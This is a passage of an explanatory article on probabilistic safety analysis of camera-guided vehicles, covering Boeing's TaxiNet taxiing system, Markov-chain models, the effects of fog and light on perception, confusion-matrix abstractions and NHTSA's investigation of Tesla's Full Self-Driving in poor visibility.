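# Closed-loop probabilistic analysis of vision-based autonomous vehicles

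## The control loop and the tools for analysing it

Closed-loop probabilistic analysis calculates the chance that a vehicle that steers by camera will have an accident. A closed loop is a system whose actions change what it senses next. The vehicle takes an image, a neural network estimates the vehicle's position from it, a controller steers accordingly, and the movement changes the next image, so errors can accumulate or cancel. The method represents this loop, along with the light and weather that affect the images, as a mathematical model containing probabilities, and a computer calculates how likely the model is to reach a failure. The approach comes from formal verification, a branch of computer science in which researchers build an exact model of a system and check whether it meets a stated requirement.

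Much of the research uses one example, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. Boeing developed it for Assured Autonomy, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) built a probabilistic model of the system's control loop in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*.

### Once round the loop

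Two quantities describe the aircraft's true state on the taxiway. The cross-track error is the aircraft's distance from the centre line, and the heading error is its angle to that line. A forward-facing camera on the right wing takes an image of the taxiway. The image depends on the state and on the environment condition, meaning the light, weather and surroundings. A perception network called TaxiNet estimates both errors from the image. A handwritten controller turns the estimates into a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes its next image from the new position.

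Păsăreanu and colleagues write the state as *s*, the camera as *c*, the perception network as *p*, the estimated state as *s_est* and the controller's action as *a*. The dynamics, which are the rules of the aircraft's movement, map *s* and *a* to the next state *s′*. One turn of the loop is then:

*s* → (camera *c*) → image → (network *p*) → *s_est* → (controller) → *a* → (dynamics) → *s′*

Most of the randomness in this chain comes from the camera. The network always gives the same estimate for the same image, but an aircraft two metres left of the line can produce many different images, depending on the sun, the clouds and the state of the lens. So *c* maps a state to a probability distribution over images, and the estimate varies even when the true position stays the same.

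TaxiNet is a network of 24 layers. Five are convolutional layers, which respond to local patterns in an image, and three are dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 neurons just before the output. It takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels. On a set of 11,108 images that Boeing supplied, its estimates of cross-track error were off by 1.185 metres on average, and its estimates of heading error by 7.86 degrees. Boeing also specified two safety limits. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the centre line, because beyond that it would have left the taxiway, and it must never turn more than 35 degrees from the line, because recovering from that angle would be difficult.

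Closed-loop tests of an early version of the system gave much worse results than an average error of 1.2 metres, against a limit of 8, would suggest. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, ran it in the flight simulator X-Plane against a stricter Boeing requirement to track the centre line of a runway to within 1.5 metres. They started the aircraft up to 8 metres off the line and gave it 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres, where it had to stay for the rest of the 30-second run. It succeeded in 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%. When the team repeated the failed runs with the true position in place of the network's estimate, every run succeeded, so the failures came from the estimates rather than the controller.

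### Why accuracy per image does not give the chance of an accident

The effect of a wrong estimate depends on the aircraft's actual position and heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues printed their model's code in the extended version of the TaxiNet study, and its simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's movement show how the effect varies. Suppose the network estimates that the aircraft is centred and pointing straight, so the controller steers straight on. If the aircraft is really at the far left of the taxiway but parallel to the line, it stays there, and the network has another chance to estimate correctly from the next image. If it is in the centre but pointing left, it drifts one band to the left, which later steering can correct. If it is at the far left and pointing left, it leaves the taxiway.

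A toy example puts numbers on this. Imagine a taxiway with two zones, centre and edge, and grass beyond the edge. The aircraft starts in the centre, and each misread image moves it one zone outwards. Engineers test the network on 1,000 images, half from each zone, and it misreads 100 of them, which makes it 90% accurate. The risk over a run of 30 images still ranges from nothing to more than four in five:

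| Misread in the centre | Misread at the edge | Effect of a correct reading at the edge | Chance of reaching the grass within 30 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | aircraft returns to the centre | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | aircraft returns to the centre | 23.5% |
| 10% | 10% | aircraft stays at the edge | 81.6% |

An accident cannot happen if the network makes no errors at the edge, however often it errs in the centre. If it can err in both zones, an accident requires two misreadings in a row when the controller recovers, but any two misreadings in the run are enough when the controller only holds its position.

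Research on self-driving cars has found the same gap. Developers often score a driving system "open loop", by comparing its planned path with the path a human driver took in a recording, so its mistakes never affect the next image. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared such scores for seven systems with their results in a simulator where the car follows its plan. The rank correlation between path error and driving score was −0.36, which with seven systems is indistinguishable from no relation. UniAD had a smaller path error than Hydra-NeXt (0.73 against 0.92) but a much lower driving score (37.7 against 65.9). A newer open-loop score that accounts for collisions and progress did far better, with a correlation of 0.90 over eight systems, though some systems still changed rank. SafeDrive fell from third to fifth because the simulator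 penalised its slow, cautious driving, so part of the remaining disagreement comes from how the benchmarks weigh progress and has little to do with accidents.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, give three causes for the gap. Recorded driving contains few dangerous moments, so an average over it mostly reflects easy ones. The usual error measure gives the same value to a harmless deviation as to one that causes a collision with a car in the next lane. Small errors also propagate once the system acts on them. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that an open-loop test uses the states an expert driver visited, whereas a car on the road ends up in states caused by its own mistakes. Perception scores can also fail to reflect how dangerous an error is. In an example from *EPSM* (2025), a car approaches a junction and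 its network fails to detect the one vehicle on a collision course. The F1-score, a common measure that combines missed and false detections, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 throughout.

### States, bins and Markov chains

Calculating the risk for the whole loop requires a model with a manageable number of states. Position and heading vary continuously, so Păsăreanu and colleagues divide them into bins. Five bands, each 3.2 metres wide, cover the 16 metres of taxiway. The centre band reaches 1.6 metres to either side of the line, and a near and a far band lie on each side of it. Heading has three bins, with "straight" covering roughly 11.7 degrees either way and "left" and "right" covering the rest up to 35 degrees. That makes 15 combinations, plus error states for an aircraft beyond either limit. The bins are coarse, so an aircraft 1.7 metres from the line and one 4.7 metres from it on the same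 side count as being in the same position.

The model that connects these states is a Markov chain, which moves between them with fixed probabilities that depend only on the present state. The toy taxiway gives a small example, using the network that misreads one image in ten in both zones and the controller that recovers. From the centre, the aircraft stays in the centre with probability 0.9 and moves to the edge with probability 0.1. From the edge, it returns to the centre with probability 0.9 and goes onto the grass with probability 0.1. The grass is an absorbing state, meaning the model never leaves it, so an accident counts even if the aircraft might have rolled back onto the tarmac.

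For a real loop the probabilities come from the chain of components. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, write the rule as a sum, which in the notation above is:

P(*s*, *s′*) = sum of Pr(*s_est* given *s*) over every *s_est* whose resulting action takes the aircraft from *s* to *s′*

The sum matters because different estimates can lead to the same action. In the TaxiNet model, an aircraft at the far left and pointing straight gets the command "turn right" whether the network places it in the far-left or the near-left band. Confusing those two bands lowers the network's accuracy but does not change where the aircraft goes.

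In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one, which is a strong assumption for camera images. If a low sun spoils one image, it will probably spoil the next. A chain whose states record only position and heading treats the resulting errors as independent, so it can understate the chance of several in a row. Including lighting conditions in the state removes the problem in principle, but requires more states and more data.

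### Unresolved choice

Some things that affect the loop have no known probability. Suppose the network on the toy taxiway misreads 5% of images in bright light and 20% in the dark, and nobody knows how often it will be dark. The model can leave the choice between bright and dark open, which computer scientists call nondeterminism. A Markov decision process allows this by giving each state one or more choices, each with its own probabilities for the next state. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines a Markov chain as the special case with one choice per state. A policy is a rule that settles every choice, which turns the decision process into a Markov chain.

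When some choices are left open, the calculation gives a range of probabilities. The toy aircraft reaches the grass within 30 images with probability 6.7% if every image is bright and 63.9% if every image is dark. Any mixture of bright and dark images gives a probability between these two, even if an adversary picks the mixture step by step. In robotics, the open choices often represent decisions that a planner has yet to make, and the computer looks for the best policy. In a safety analysis, they can represent whatever might happen in the environment, and the goal is to find the worst policy.

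Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, went further and left the network's estimates open in the taxiing system. They first checked the controller and the dynamics with perfect perception, to find any faults unrelated to the network. They then allowed arbitrary estimates and computed exactly which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft safe. This gives a strict requirement on the network but no probability of an accident, because in the worst case an accident is certain. Under the movement rules of the probabilistic TaxiNet model, two suitably wrong estimates are enough to take a centred, straight aircraft past the heading limit, but the analysis does not account for how often such estimates occur.

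### What a probabilistic model checker computes

A probabilistic model checker is a program that calculates the probability that a model satisfies a stated property. Users write the property in a temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about how events unfold over time. The two safety limits of the taxiing system become:

P=? [ F (|cte| > 8 m) ]

P=? [ F (|he| > 35°) ]

Here *cte* and *he* are the cross-track and heading errors, F means "eventually", and P=? stands for the probability to be computed. The first line is therefore the probability that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway. *The P operator*, a manual page for PRISM, one such program, also describes a form that returns yes or no, such as P<0.1 [ F … ]. It describes Pmin=? and Pmax=? too, which give the lowest and highest probability over all policies when the model contains open choices.

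"Eventually" needs a time limit to be informative. If misreadings are possible in both zones of the toy taxiway, an aircraft that taxis forever will reach the grass with probability 1. Analysts therefore fix a horizon, the number of time steps over which they calculate the failure probability. PRISM can put a step limit on F, but the limit applies to every transition in the model, and the TaxiNet code uses five transitions per turn of the loop. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead added a counter that stops the model after a chosen number of turns.

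The calculation works backwards from the failure. Write C(*n*) and E(*n*) for the probability of reaching the grass within *n* steps from the centre and from the edge, with both equal to 0 at *n* = 0. For the network that misreads one image in ten and the controller that recovers:

C(*n*) = 0.9 × C(*n*−1) + 0.1 × E(*n*−1)

E(*n*) = 0.9 × C(*n*−1) + 0.1 × 1

One step gives C = 0 and E = 0.1, two steps give C = 0.01, three give C = 0.019, and thirty give the 23.5% in the table. When the model leaves choices open, the program takes the largest or smallest result over the available choices at each step. Without a horizon, it solves a system of equations with one unknown per state. Simulation would estimate the same quantities from random runs and would need a great many to find a rare failure. The model checker covers every path through the model, so its answer has no sampling error, but any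 mistake in the model's probabilities carries over into the result.

The two most common programs in this work, PRISM and Storm, are both free. PRISM reached version 4.11 in October 2026, and Păsăreanu and colleagues wrote the TaxiNet model in its modelling language. Storm, at version 1.13.0 since May 2026, accepts the same language. Their main constraint is model size, since most techniques hold the entire model in memory. Regular models can still be very large: *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) mentions an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol with more than 10 billion states. The same survey describes uses in airbags, pacemakers and spacecraft, and lists components that rely on machine learning among the field's open challenges.

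### Why images defeat direct proof

A proof that the aircraft can never leave the taxiway would be a stronger guarantee than any probability. Researchers have proved closed-loop safety for vehicles whose sensors produce only a few numbers, such as distances. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that these proofs become intractable for cameras. A single TaxiNet image has 216,000 numbers, three colour values for each of 72,000 pixels. The proof would have to track every image the camera might produce through all 24 layers of the network, at each turn of the loop. Watson and colleagues note that such methods generally handle only networks of modest size.

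Even with faster computers, the proof would need a mathematical description of which images can occur at a given position, in all light and weather, and nobody has one for a real taxiway. A proof that covers all conceivable images must also cover patterns that no camera would ever record, and it fails if the network errs on even one of them. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore left the pixels out of their model and used a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network gave each estimate for each true state.

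## How light, weather and the camera change what the network sees

A confusion matrix describes a network only under the conditions in which engineers took the test images. A table from sunny afternoons may be a poor guide to foggy mornings. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write the image *o* as:

*o* = *g*(*s*, *e*)

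Here *s* is the state, *g* is the sensor and *e* is the environment condition, treated as a random draw from an unknown distribution. A physical model would have to specify both *g* and *e*. Researchers have built detailed camera models for a few tasks, mainly road following, but Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* that these are hard to extend to visually complex scenes.

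### From the scene to the lens

The light a camera receives from a patch of tarmac depends on how much falls there and how much the surface reflects. Direct sun casts sharp shadows, while cloud spreads the light and makes shadows fainter. Wet tarmac can reflect the sky like a mirror, so a painted line may stand out less even after the rain has stopped. At night most of the light comes from a few lamps and weakens quickly with distance.

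A model of illumination must include the height and direction of the sun, the cloud cover, any lamps, the reflectance of each surface when wet and dry, and the shape of everything that casts a shadow, including the vehicle. It must also include the vehicle's heading, because in the evening the sun shines into the camera of an aircraft taxiing west but not into that of one taxiing east on the same taxiway.

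Fog changes the light on its way to the camera. Its droplets scatter some of the light coming from an object, and they also scatter daylight into the camera's line of sight, which lays a pale veil over the image. The standard description is Koschmieder's law, which *FogDrive* (2026), a set of simulated driving images, applies to every pixel:

*I* = *J* × *t* + *A* × (1 − *t*), where *t* = exp(−*β* × *d*)

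*J* is the brightness of the object in clear air, *A* is the brightness of the fog, and *d* is the distance to the object. The extinction coefficient *β* rises with fog density. The fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera, *t*, falls exponentially with distance.

Visibility is the distance at which an object's contrast has dropped to 5% of its value in clear air. At that distance *t* is 0.05, so *β* = ln(20) ÷ visibility. If visibility is 100 metres, *β* is about 0.030 per metre, and an object 50 metres away keeps exp(−0.030 × 50), or about 22%, of its clear-air contrast.

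Suppose that, on a pixel brightness scale from 0 to 255, a white line measures 200 in clear air, the tarmac 80 and the fog 220. In the fog, at 50 metres, the line appears at 216 and the tarmac at 189. The difference between them shrinks from 120 levels to 27, and the tarmac is almost as bright as the line was in clear air.

| Visibility | Contrast left at 25 m | at 50 m | at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
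| 165 m | 64% | 40% | 16% |
| 100 m | 47% | 22% | 5% |
| 50 m | 22% | 5% | 0.25% |

Loss of contrast matters more the farther ahead the vehicle needs to look. With a visibility of 100 metres, a centre line 10 metres in front of an aircraft keeps 74% of its contrast. A car on a motorway may have to react to a stopped vehicle 100 metres away, which keeps only 5%.

The equation requires the fog's density and brightness and the distance to whatever each pixel shows, and it assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere. But fog can fill only part of the view, such as the space just in front of an object. This observation motivated *Fog-FWL* (2026), a dataset for lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Researchers used a fog machine to put patches of fog between the sensor and parked targets, and parts of the targets disappeared from the data. A model of patchy fog needs a separate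 density along every line of sight.

Rain also scatters light in the air, and it sticks to the lens. Each drop acts as a small extra lens that distorts or blurs part of the image, and it can stay there for many images in a row. A model must include the size and position of the drops, how long they last, and the effect of any device that clears them, such as the one in *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026). Dirt stays on the lens even longer than rain. It does the most harm when the sun is low, because each speck spreads sunlight across the image, so a dirty lens that works well at noon may be nearly useless at sunset.

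### Inside the camera

The sensor counts the light that arrives during the exposure, the short time for which it collects light for one image. Electronics then multiply the count by a factor called the gain. Roughly:

pixel value = gain × (light collected + noise), up to a fixed maximum

In glare, a white line and the tarmac around it can both reach the maximum pixel value of 255, and no later processing can then recover the line. Most cameras adjust their exposure and gain automatically to avoid this, but they set them for the image as a whole, so a bright sky can make the camera darken the ground. The adjustment also takes time, so a vehicle leaving a tunnel may record several overexposed images.

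In the dark, a longer exposure lets the camera collect more light but blurs anything that moves. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 60 centimetres during an exposure of a fiftieth of a second. Raising the gain instead avoids the blur but amplifies the noise along with the signal. Some of that noise comes from the light itself, because photons arrive at random. If a pixel collects *N* photons on average, the count varies by about the square root of *N*, which is 1% of the average for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100.

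Noise also makes the line harder to see in fog. In the foggy scene of the worked example, the line at 100 metres differs from the tarmac by only 6 levels, so noise of a few levels can hide it. Fog at dusk can therefore do more harm than separate tests of fog and dusk would suggest.

Software then fills in the colours, reduces noise, sharpens edges, compresses the range of brightness and resizes the image. Each step can remove or exaggerate detail that a network relies on. A model of the camera must include the exposure, gain, noise, movement during the exposure and exact processing software. Because automatic exposure reacts to earlier images, the model must also store some information about them.

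### Measured losses in darkness and bad weather

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors, networks that find cars, buses, trucks and people in an image, on 12,424 images from clear days. They then tested the detectors, without further training, on real images of fog, rain, snow and night to measure how much of their performance they kept. The score, mean average precision, accounts for both missed and false detections. It counts a detection as correct if its box and the true box overlap in at least half of the total area they cover.

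The largest drop in score was 62.90%, at night, which would take a detector from 0.50 on clear days to about 0.19. DETR, the least robust detector, kept on average 69% of its clear-weather score across the four conditions. Scores fell most for buses and least for cars. The YOLO detectors' stated confidence came closest to how often they were right.

These figures probably overstate the effect of weather on a commercial system, because its developers would include night and rain in the training data. Some of the drop may also come from differences in cameras and places between the two datasets, since the clear images are from BDD100K and the bad-weather images are from ACDC. The results for single classes rest on few examples, such as 23 buses in the fog images and 22 trucks in the night images. Still, a loss this large means that an error rate averaged over all conditions can be far from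 the rate in any one of them.

Simulators allow finer control over these conditions. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) varied cloud, rain and fog from 0 to 100%, moved the sun through every direction and height, and partly hid the objects the network had to find. Dense fog and low light, combined with more hidden objects, degraded detection significantly. Neither experiment closed the loop, so neither measured the effect on accidents.

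### Light and cloud in the taxiing simulator

Fremont and colleagues ran an early closed-loop test of the effects of weather on the Boeing taxiing system, and the early network kept to the centre line in only 55.2% of runs. They used VerifAI, a toolkit that searches for conditions in which a system fails. For each run, VerifAI chose the aircraft's starting position and angle, one of six types of cloud, the amount of rain, and a time between 6 am and 6 pm. Boeing had not told the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they could not aim the search at known gaps in the training data.

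Time of day had a large effect. The system succeeded in almost every run in the late morning and consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. The effect of cloud varied with the time of day. The system did much worse under dark stratus cloud than under a clear sky at 8 am, but much better under the cloud at 2 pm.

The afternoon result was puzzling, because a clear sky at 2 pm gives a bright, sharp image and the network did very well at noon. Comparing images from different times, the researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it. Cloud makes the shadow much fainter. To test whether the shadow explained the result, they ran the system under a cloudless sky at many times of day, with shadows on and off in the simulator. Without shadows, the irregular afternoon results disappeared.

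A table that sorts images only into "bright" and "dark" would not have revealed this failure, because the harmful images were bright. It also would not have revealed a fault unrelated to light. About 1,450 metres along the runway, another runway crosses it and interrupts the centre line and edge markings. Aircraft that started near this point veered completely off the runway.

Fremont and colleagues retrained the network on the same number of images as before, but chosen to cover a wide mix of positions, times and weather. The system now kept to the line in 82% of about 4,000 runs and left the runway in 3.9%, compared with 9.1% before. When they spread the training conditions more evenly, using Halton sampling, those figures improved to 83% and 0.6%. Performance became steady through the day under every type of cloud, though the crossing still caused failures.

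All these percentages depend on the mix of conditions the researchers chose. Two-thirds of their runs were dry, and every daylight hour was equally likely. An airline with many early departures would have had a higher failure rate with the same original network and controller.

### The Tesla investigation

An investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) provides evidence from public roads. The system steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision. In mid-2021, Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone, and introduced software meant to detect when camera visibility deteriorates and warn the driver.

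NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla vehicles in October 2024, after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes this as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal.

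According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system in the reviewed crashes either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since developed an update to the warning software that, by its own analysis, might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

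In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for the maximum distance at which the system can detect an object in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked how long the system takes to detect that its view has deteriorated, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. A closed-loop model of the car would need the same quantities. The investigation was still open in early December 2026.

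The nine crashes alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate, and NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. The July letter includes a request for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but calculating a rate for fog or glare would require the distance driven in those conditions.

### Why representative images are hard to get

Dangerous conditions are often rare, and testers cannot schedule them. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, by Mohamed and Huang (2026), notes that foggy images also contain fewer objects to detect, because fewer people drive or walk in fog. Rain varies from minute to minute, and *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) notes that a team testing on real roads cannot repeat a test with the same rain intensity and the same traffic. Test sites such as Jtown and Cerema's PAVIN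 platform produce rain and fog on demand, but only over a limited area.

Each image also needs a label giving the true state before it can be counted in a confusion matrix. For a taxiing aircraft, this requires measuring its position and heading without the camera. For an object detector, people usually draw the boxes by hand, which is difficult when fog hides the object from them too. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) gives this difficulty as a reason for adding artificial fog to clear images, and also states that real datasets rarely record the visibility. If engineers keep only the images that people can label with confidence, they may discard many of the worst ones and underestimate the error rates.

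Combinations of conditions multiply quickly. Six types of cloud, four levels of rain and twelve hours of daylight give 288 settings, although some pairings of cloud and rain do not occur. With the 15 combinations of position and heading in the TaxiNet model, that makes 4,320 cases. Boeing's 11,108 test images would average fewer than three per case, and a reliable error rate needs many more. Fog, a dirty lens and the camera's settings would add further cases.

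The camera changes over time. Its lens gets scratched, its sensor ages and its mounting can shift. If the mounting twists by one degree, the network's estimate of the heading will be off by about one degree in every image, an error that does not average out. Software updates can also change the images suddenly. Tesla has publicly described a "direct photon-counting" capability that it says removes the degradation from glare, but in March 2026 NHTSA did not know when the company had introduced it or which vehicles had it. Images taken before such an update may no longer represent what the camera produces.

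Simulation solves several of these problems because it can produce any weather on request and record the true state exactly. But simulated images differ from real ones, sometimes in simple ways. Fremont and colleagues found that X-Plane seemed to draw no rain below a setting of about 25%. *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025) estimates the distance to an object from the height of each pixel in the image, so the roof of a nearby truck gets more fog than its wheels. It also gives a fog coefficient of 0.0375 for a visibility of 100 metres, where the formula gives 0.030. The printed value corresponds to a visibility of only 80 metres.

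Fog labels differ between studies. A coefficient of 0.03 is "light fog" in *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) and "moderate" in *FogDrive*, so an error rate for "moderate fog" means little without the visibility in metres.

More realistic simulation helps, but images that look realistic to people can still make a detector worse. Mohamed and Huang wrote a fog simulator that corrects two common faults, a blue or green tint and distant areas that stay clear. In 440 comparisons, people preferred its images to those of an established simulator 93% of the time. The researchers then trained detectors on the simulated fog and adapted them to real fog with the usual settings. The simulated images made the detectors worse, because the detectors retained patterns from them that did not suit real fog. When the researchers raised the learning rate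 tenfold, the real images overwrote more of the earlier training. The detectors then scored higher than those trained only on real fog, but by at most 0.0117 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A distribution shift is a difference between the images used to build a model and those encountered in operation. If the probability of leaving the taxiway is estimated from simulated images, such a shift is present from the first day of operation. Its size is unknown until someone collects real images with known true states, which are hardest to obtain in the conditions where the risk is greatest.

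## Replacing the camera and network with measured error probabilities

Păsăreanu and colleagues replace the camera and the network in their loop with a table that gives the probability of each estimate for each true state. They get these probabilities by counting how often the network's estimates are wrong, which avoids a physical model of light, weather and the camera.

### The perception abstraction

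Together, the camera *c* and the network *p* map each state to a probability distribution over estimates. This combined map, written α, is the perception abstraction:

α(*s*, *s_est*) = probability that *p*(image) = *s_est*, for an image drawn at random from *c*(*s*)

The loop then contains no images:

*s* → (abstraction α) → *s_est* → (controller) → *a* → (dynamics) → *s′*

Light and weather still affect the probabilities in α, but the model no longer represents them separately. The group first explored the idea in DeepDECS, a method for generating controllers with safety guarantees.

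The definition is exact, but nobody knows the distribution *c*(*s*), so the team estimates α from test images with known true states. If *C*(*s*, *s_est*) is the number of images of state *s* for which the network gave the estimate *s_est*, then:

α(*s*, *s_est*) ≈ *C*(*s*, *s_est*) ÷ (number of test images of state *s*)

Each count is divided by the total for its own state, so the test set does not need to contain the states in realistic proportions. Engineers can collect as many images as they like from near the edge of the taxiway, even if an aircraft spends little time there. But the images of each state need a realistic mix of light and weather.

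### From metres and degrees to classes

A confusion matrix needs a limited number of possible estimates, but TaxiNet outputs two continuous numbers, such as 2.3 metres and 4 degrees. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore sort both the estimates and the true values into the model's five position bands and three heading bins, which become the classes of the confusion matrix.

Because the model sorts positions into bands, an estimate counts as an error only if it falls in a different band from the aircraft's true position. If the aircraft is 1.5 metres right of the line and the network estimates 1.7, the estimate is 20 centimetres off and counts as an error, because the centre band ends at 1.6 metres. If the aircraft is 1.5 metres left and the network estimates 1.5 metres right, the estimate is 3 metres off but counts as correct, because both are in the centre band. This suits the model's controller,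 which gives the same command for every estimate in a band, but would not suit one that steers harder as the estimated distance from the line grows. The team leaves that case for future work.

TaxiNet's outputs always lie within 8 metres and 35 degrees, so its estimates cannot indicate that the aircraft has left the taxiway, even when it has.

### The measured tables

Boeing's 11,108 test images give this confusion matrix for heading, with the estimated probabilities in brackets:

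| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 (0.957) | 91 (0.043) | 0 (0) | 2,101 |
| Straight | 2,139 (0.304) | 4,748 (0.675) | 148 (0.021) | 7,035 |
| Right | 211 (0.107) | 744 (0.377) | 1,017 (0.516) | 1,972 |

The aircraft was pointing straight in 7,035 images. The network classified 4,748 of these correctly, a proportion of 0.675, and misclassified 2,139 as "left" and only 148 as "right". Its accuracy across all headings was 70.0%, but it was 95.7% when the aircraft pointed left and 51.6% when it pointed right. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position on the right wing may explain the difference.

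The 211 images in the bottom left cell matter most for safety. In these images, the aircraft pointed right but the network estimated that it pointed left. The controller responds by turning further right, unless the network also estimates that the aircraft is to the right of the line. Under the model's movement rules, that one turn takes the aircraft past the heading limit.

For position, the network was right 62.4% of the time. The extended version of the study by Păsăreanu and colleagues gives the full counts, shown here as percentages of each row:

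| True position | Est. far left | Est. near left | Est. centre | Est. near right | Est. far right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 25.4 | 36.4 | 38.2 | 0 | 0 | 398 |
| Near left | 0.4 | 36.8 | 62.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 2,693 |
| Centre | 0 | 1.0 | 84.2 | 14.8 | 0 | 4,084 |
| Near right | 0 | 0.1 | 33.9 | 65.8 | 0.2 | 3,304 |
| Far right | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 40.4 | 35.6 | 629 |

The network is most accurate in the centre, probably because most of its training images came from aircraft following the line. It is least accurate at the edges, where an error is most dangerous. At the far left it is wrong about three-quarters of the time, but about half of those errors are harmless because they place the aircraft at the near left, which leads to the same steering command. The harmful errors are the 38.2% that place it in the centre, because the controller may then not steer back.

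The network placed the aircraft on the wrong side of the line in 8 of 7,024 off-centre images. Păsăreanu and colleagues remark that it makes no "blatant" errors such as this, which is almost true for position but not for heading, as the 211 images show. The tables give zero probability to any error that never occurred in the test, so the model treats it as impossible when it may only be rare. The team notes that a formal proof about the network could confirm that such an error cannot happen.

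### What the replacement gains

The two tables contain 34 probabilities, 25 for position and 9 for heading. In the analysis, they replace the sky, the lens and a 24-layer network. Their size depends only on the number of classes, so a network a hundred times larger would need no more entries.

The method also needs no model of the camera and no access to the inside of the network. A supplier could keep its design secret and let the analysts run the network on labelled images. When the network is retrained, the analysts replace the tables and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Developers usually make confusion matrices anyway, so the extra work is small, and they can use the tables to see where the network needs improvement. Boeing began retraining TaxiNet after seeing these results.

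### What the replacement assumes

The test images must be representative and independent. Suppose a network misreads 10% of images in sunshine and 50% in fog. A test set with nine sunny images for each foggy one gives an error rate of 14%, but at an airport that is foggy half the time the true rate is 30%. Images are not independent when they are successive frames of a video. A hundred nearly identical frames from one pass along the taxiway carry little more information than a single frame, so a table built from them looks more precise than it is.

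The distribution of images must also stay fixed. Snow, fresh paint or a new taxiway surface can change it, and nothing in the tables shows that they are out of date. Păsăreanu and colleagues state both assumptions and call relaxing them "a challenging but important task".

The analysis also assumes that the chance of each error depends only on the aircraft's class of position and heading. All aircraft in the same class share a row of the table, although their cameras may see different views. The state also omits the distance travelled along the taxiway. A table would therefore average the failures that Fremont and colleagues found near the crossing runway over the whole route, even though the aircraft meets several of them in succession.

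The state doesn't include the lighting either. Watson and colleagues point out that combining bright and dark images in one table amounts to choosing the lighting at random at each step, so they build two tables, one for bright images and one for dark.

Finally, Păsăreanu and colleagues treat position and heading errors as independent to keep the model simple. This assumption can have a large effect because the two errors can cancel. For example, suppose an aircraft is centred and pointing straight. The controller turns left if the network places the aircraft to the right of the line, and turns right if the network estimates that it points left. If the network makes both mistakes at once, the controller correctly steers straight on.

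If the errors are independent, the two tables imply that this aircraft makes an unnecessary turn 39% of the time. The same tables allow any figure from 17% to 48%, depending on how often the errors coincide. The errors are probably related, since both estimates come from the same image and a shadow across the centre line could make both wrong.

The separate tables also ignore any effect of the true heading on position errors. A single table covering all 15 combinations of position and heading would remove both problems. But it would have 225 entries, and the 398 far-left images would be split among three headings.

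### The car and the pedestrian

The idea of building a Markov chain from a confusion matrix predates the TaxiNet study. Earlier robotics research used Markov chains to analyse sensor errors but assumed that the error probabilities were known. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) took these probabilities from a confusion matrix. Păsăreanu and colleagues later added run-time guards and confidence intervals.

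In their example, a car drives along a road divided into 65 cells, and a pedestrian may be waiting beside cell 57. The car must stop at cell 56 if a pedestrian is there, but not if there is another object or nothing. In every case, it must not stop before cell 56. At each step the network labels the place beside cell 57 "pedestrian", "object" or "empty", and the car acts on the latest label. It can change its speed by only one cell per step. The probabilities of the car's moves are calculated from the label probabilities using the same sum as for the taxiing aircraft.

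In an illustrative confusion matrix, the network labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as an object with probability 2/15 and as an empty place with probability 3/15. A car that starts at the top speed of 10 must brake at every one of ten steps to stop in time. Both "pedestrian" and "object" make it slow down, so either label will do for the first nine steps. Only "pedestrian" brings it to a complete stop at the last:

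(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089

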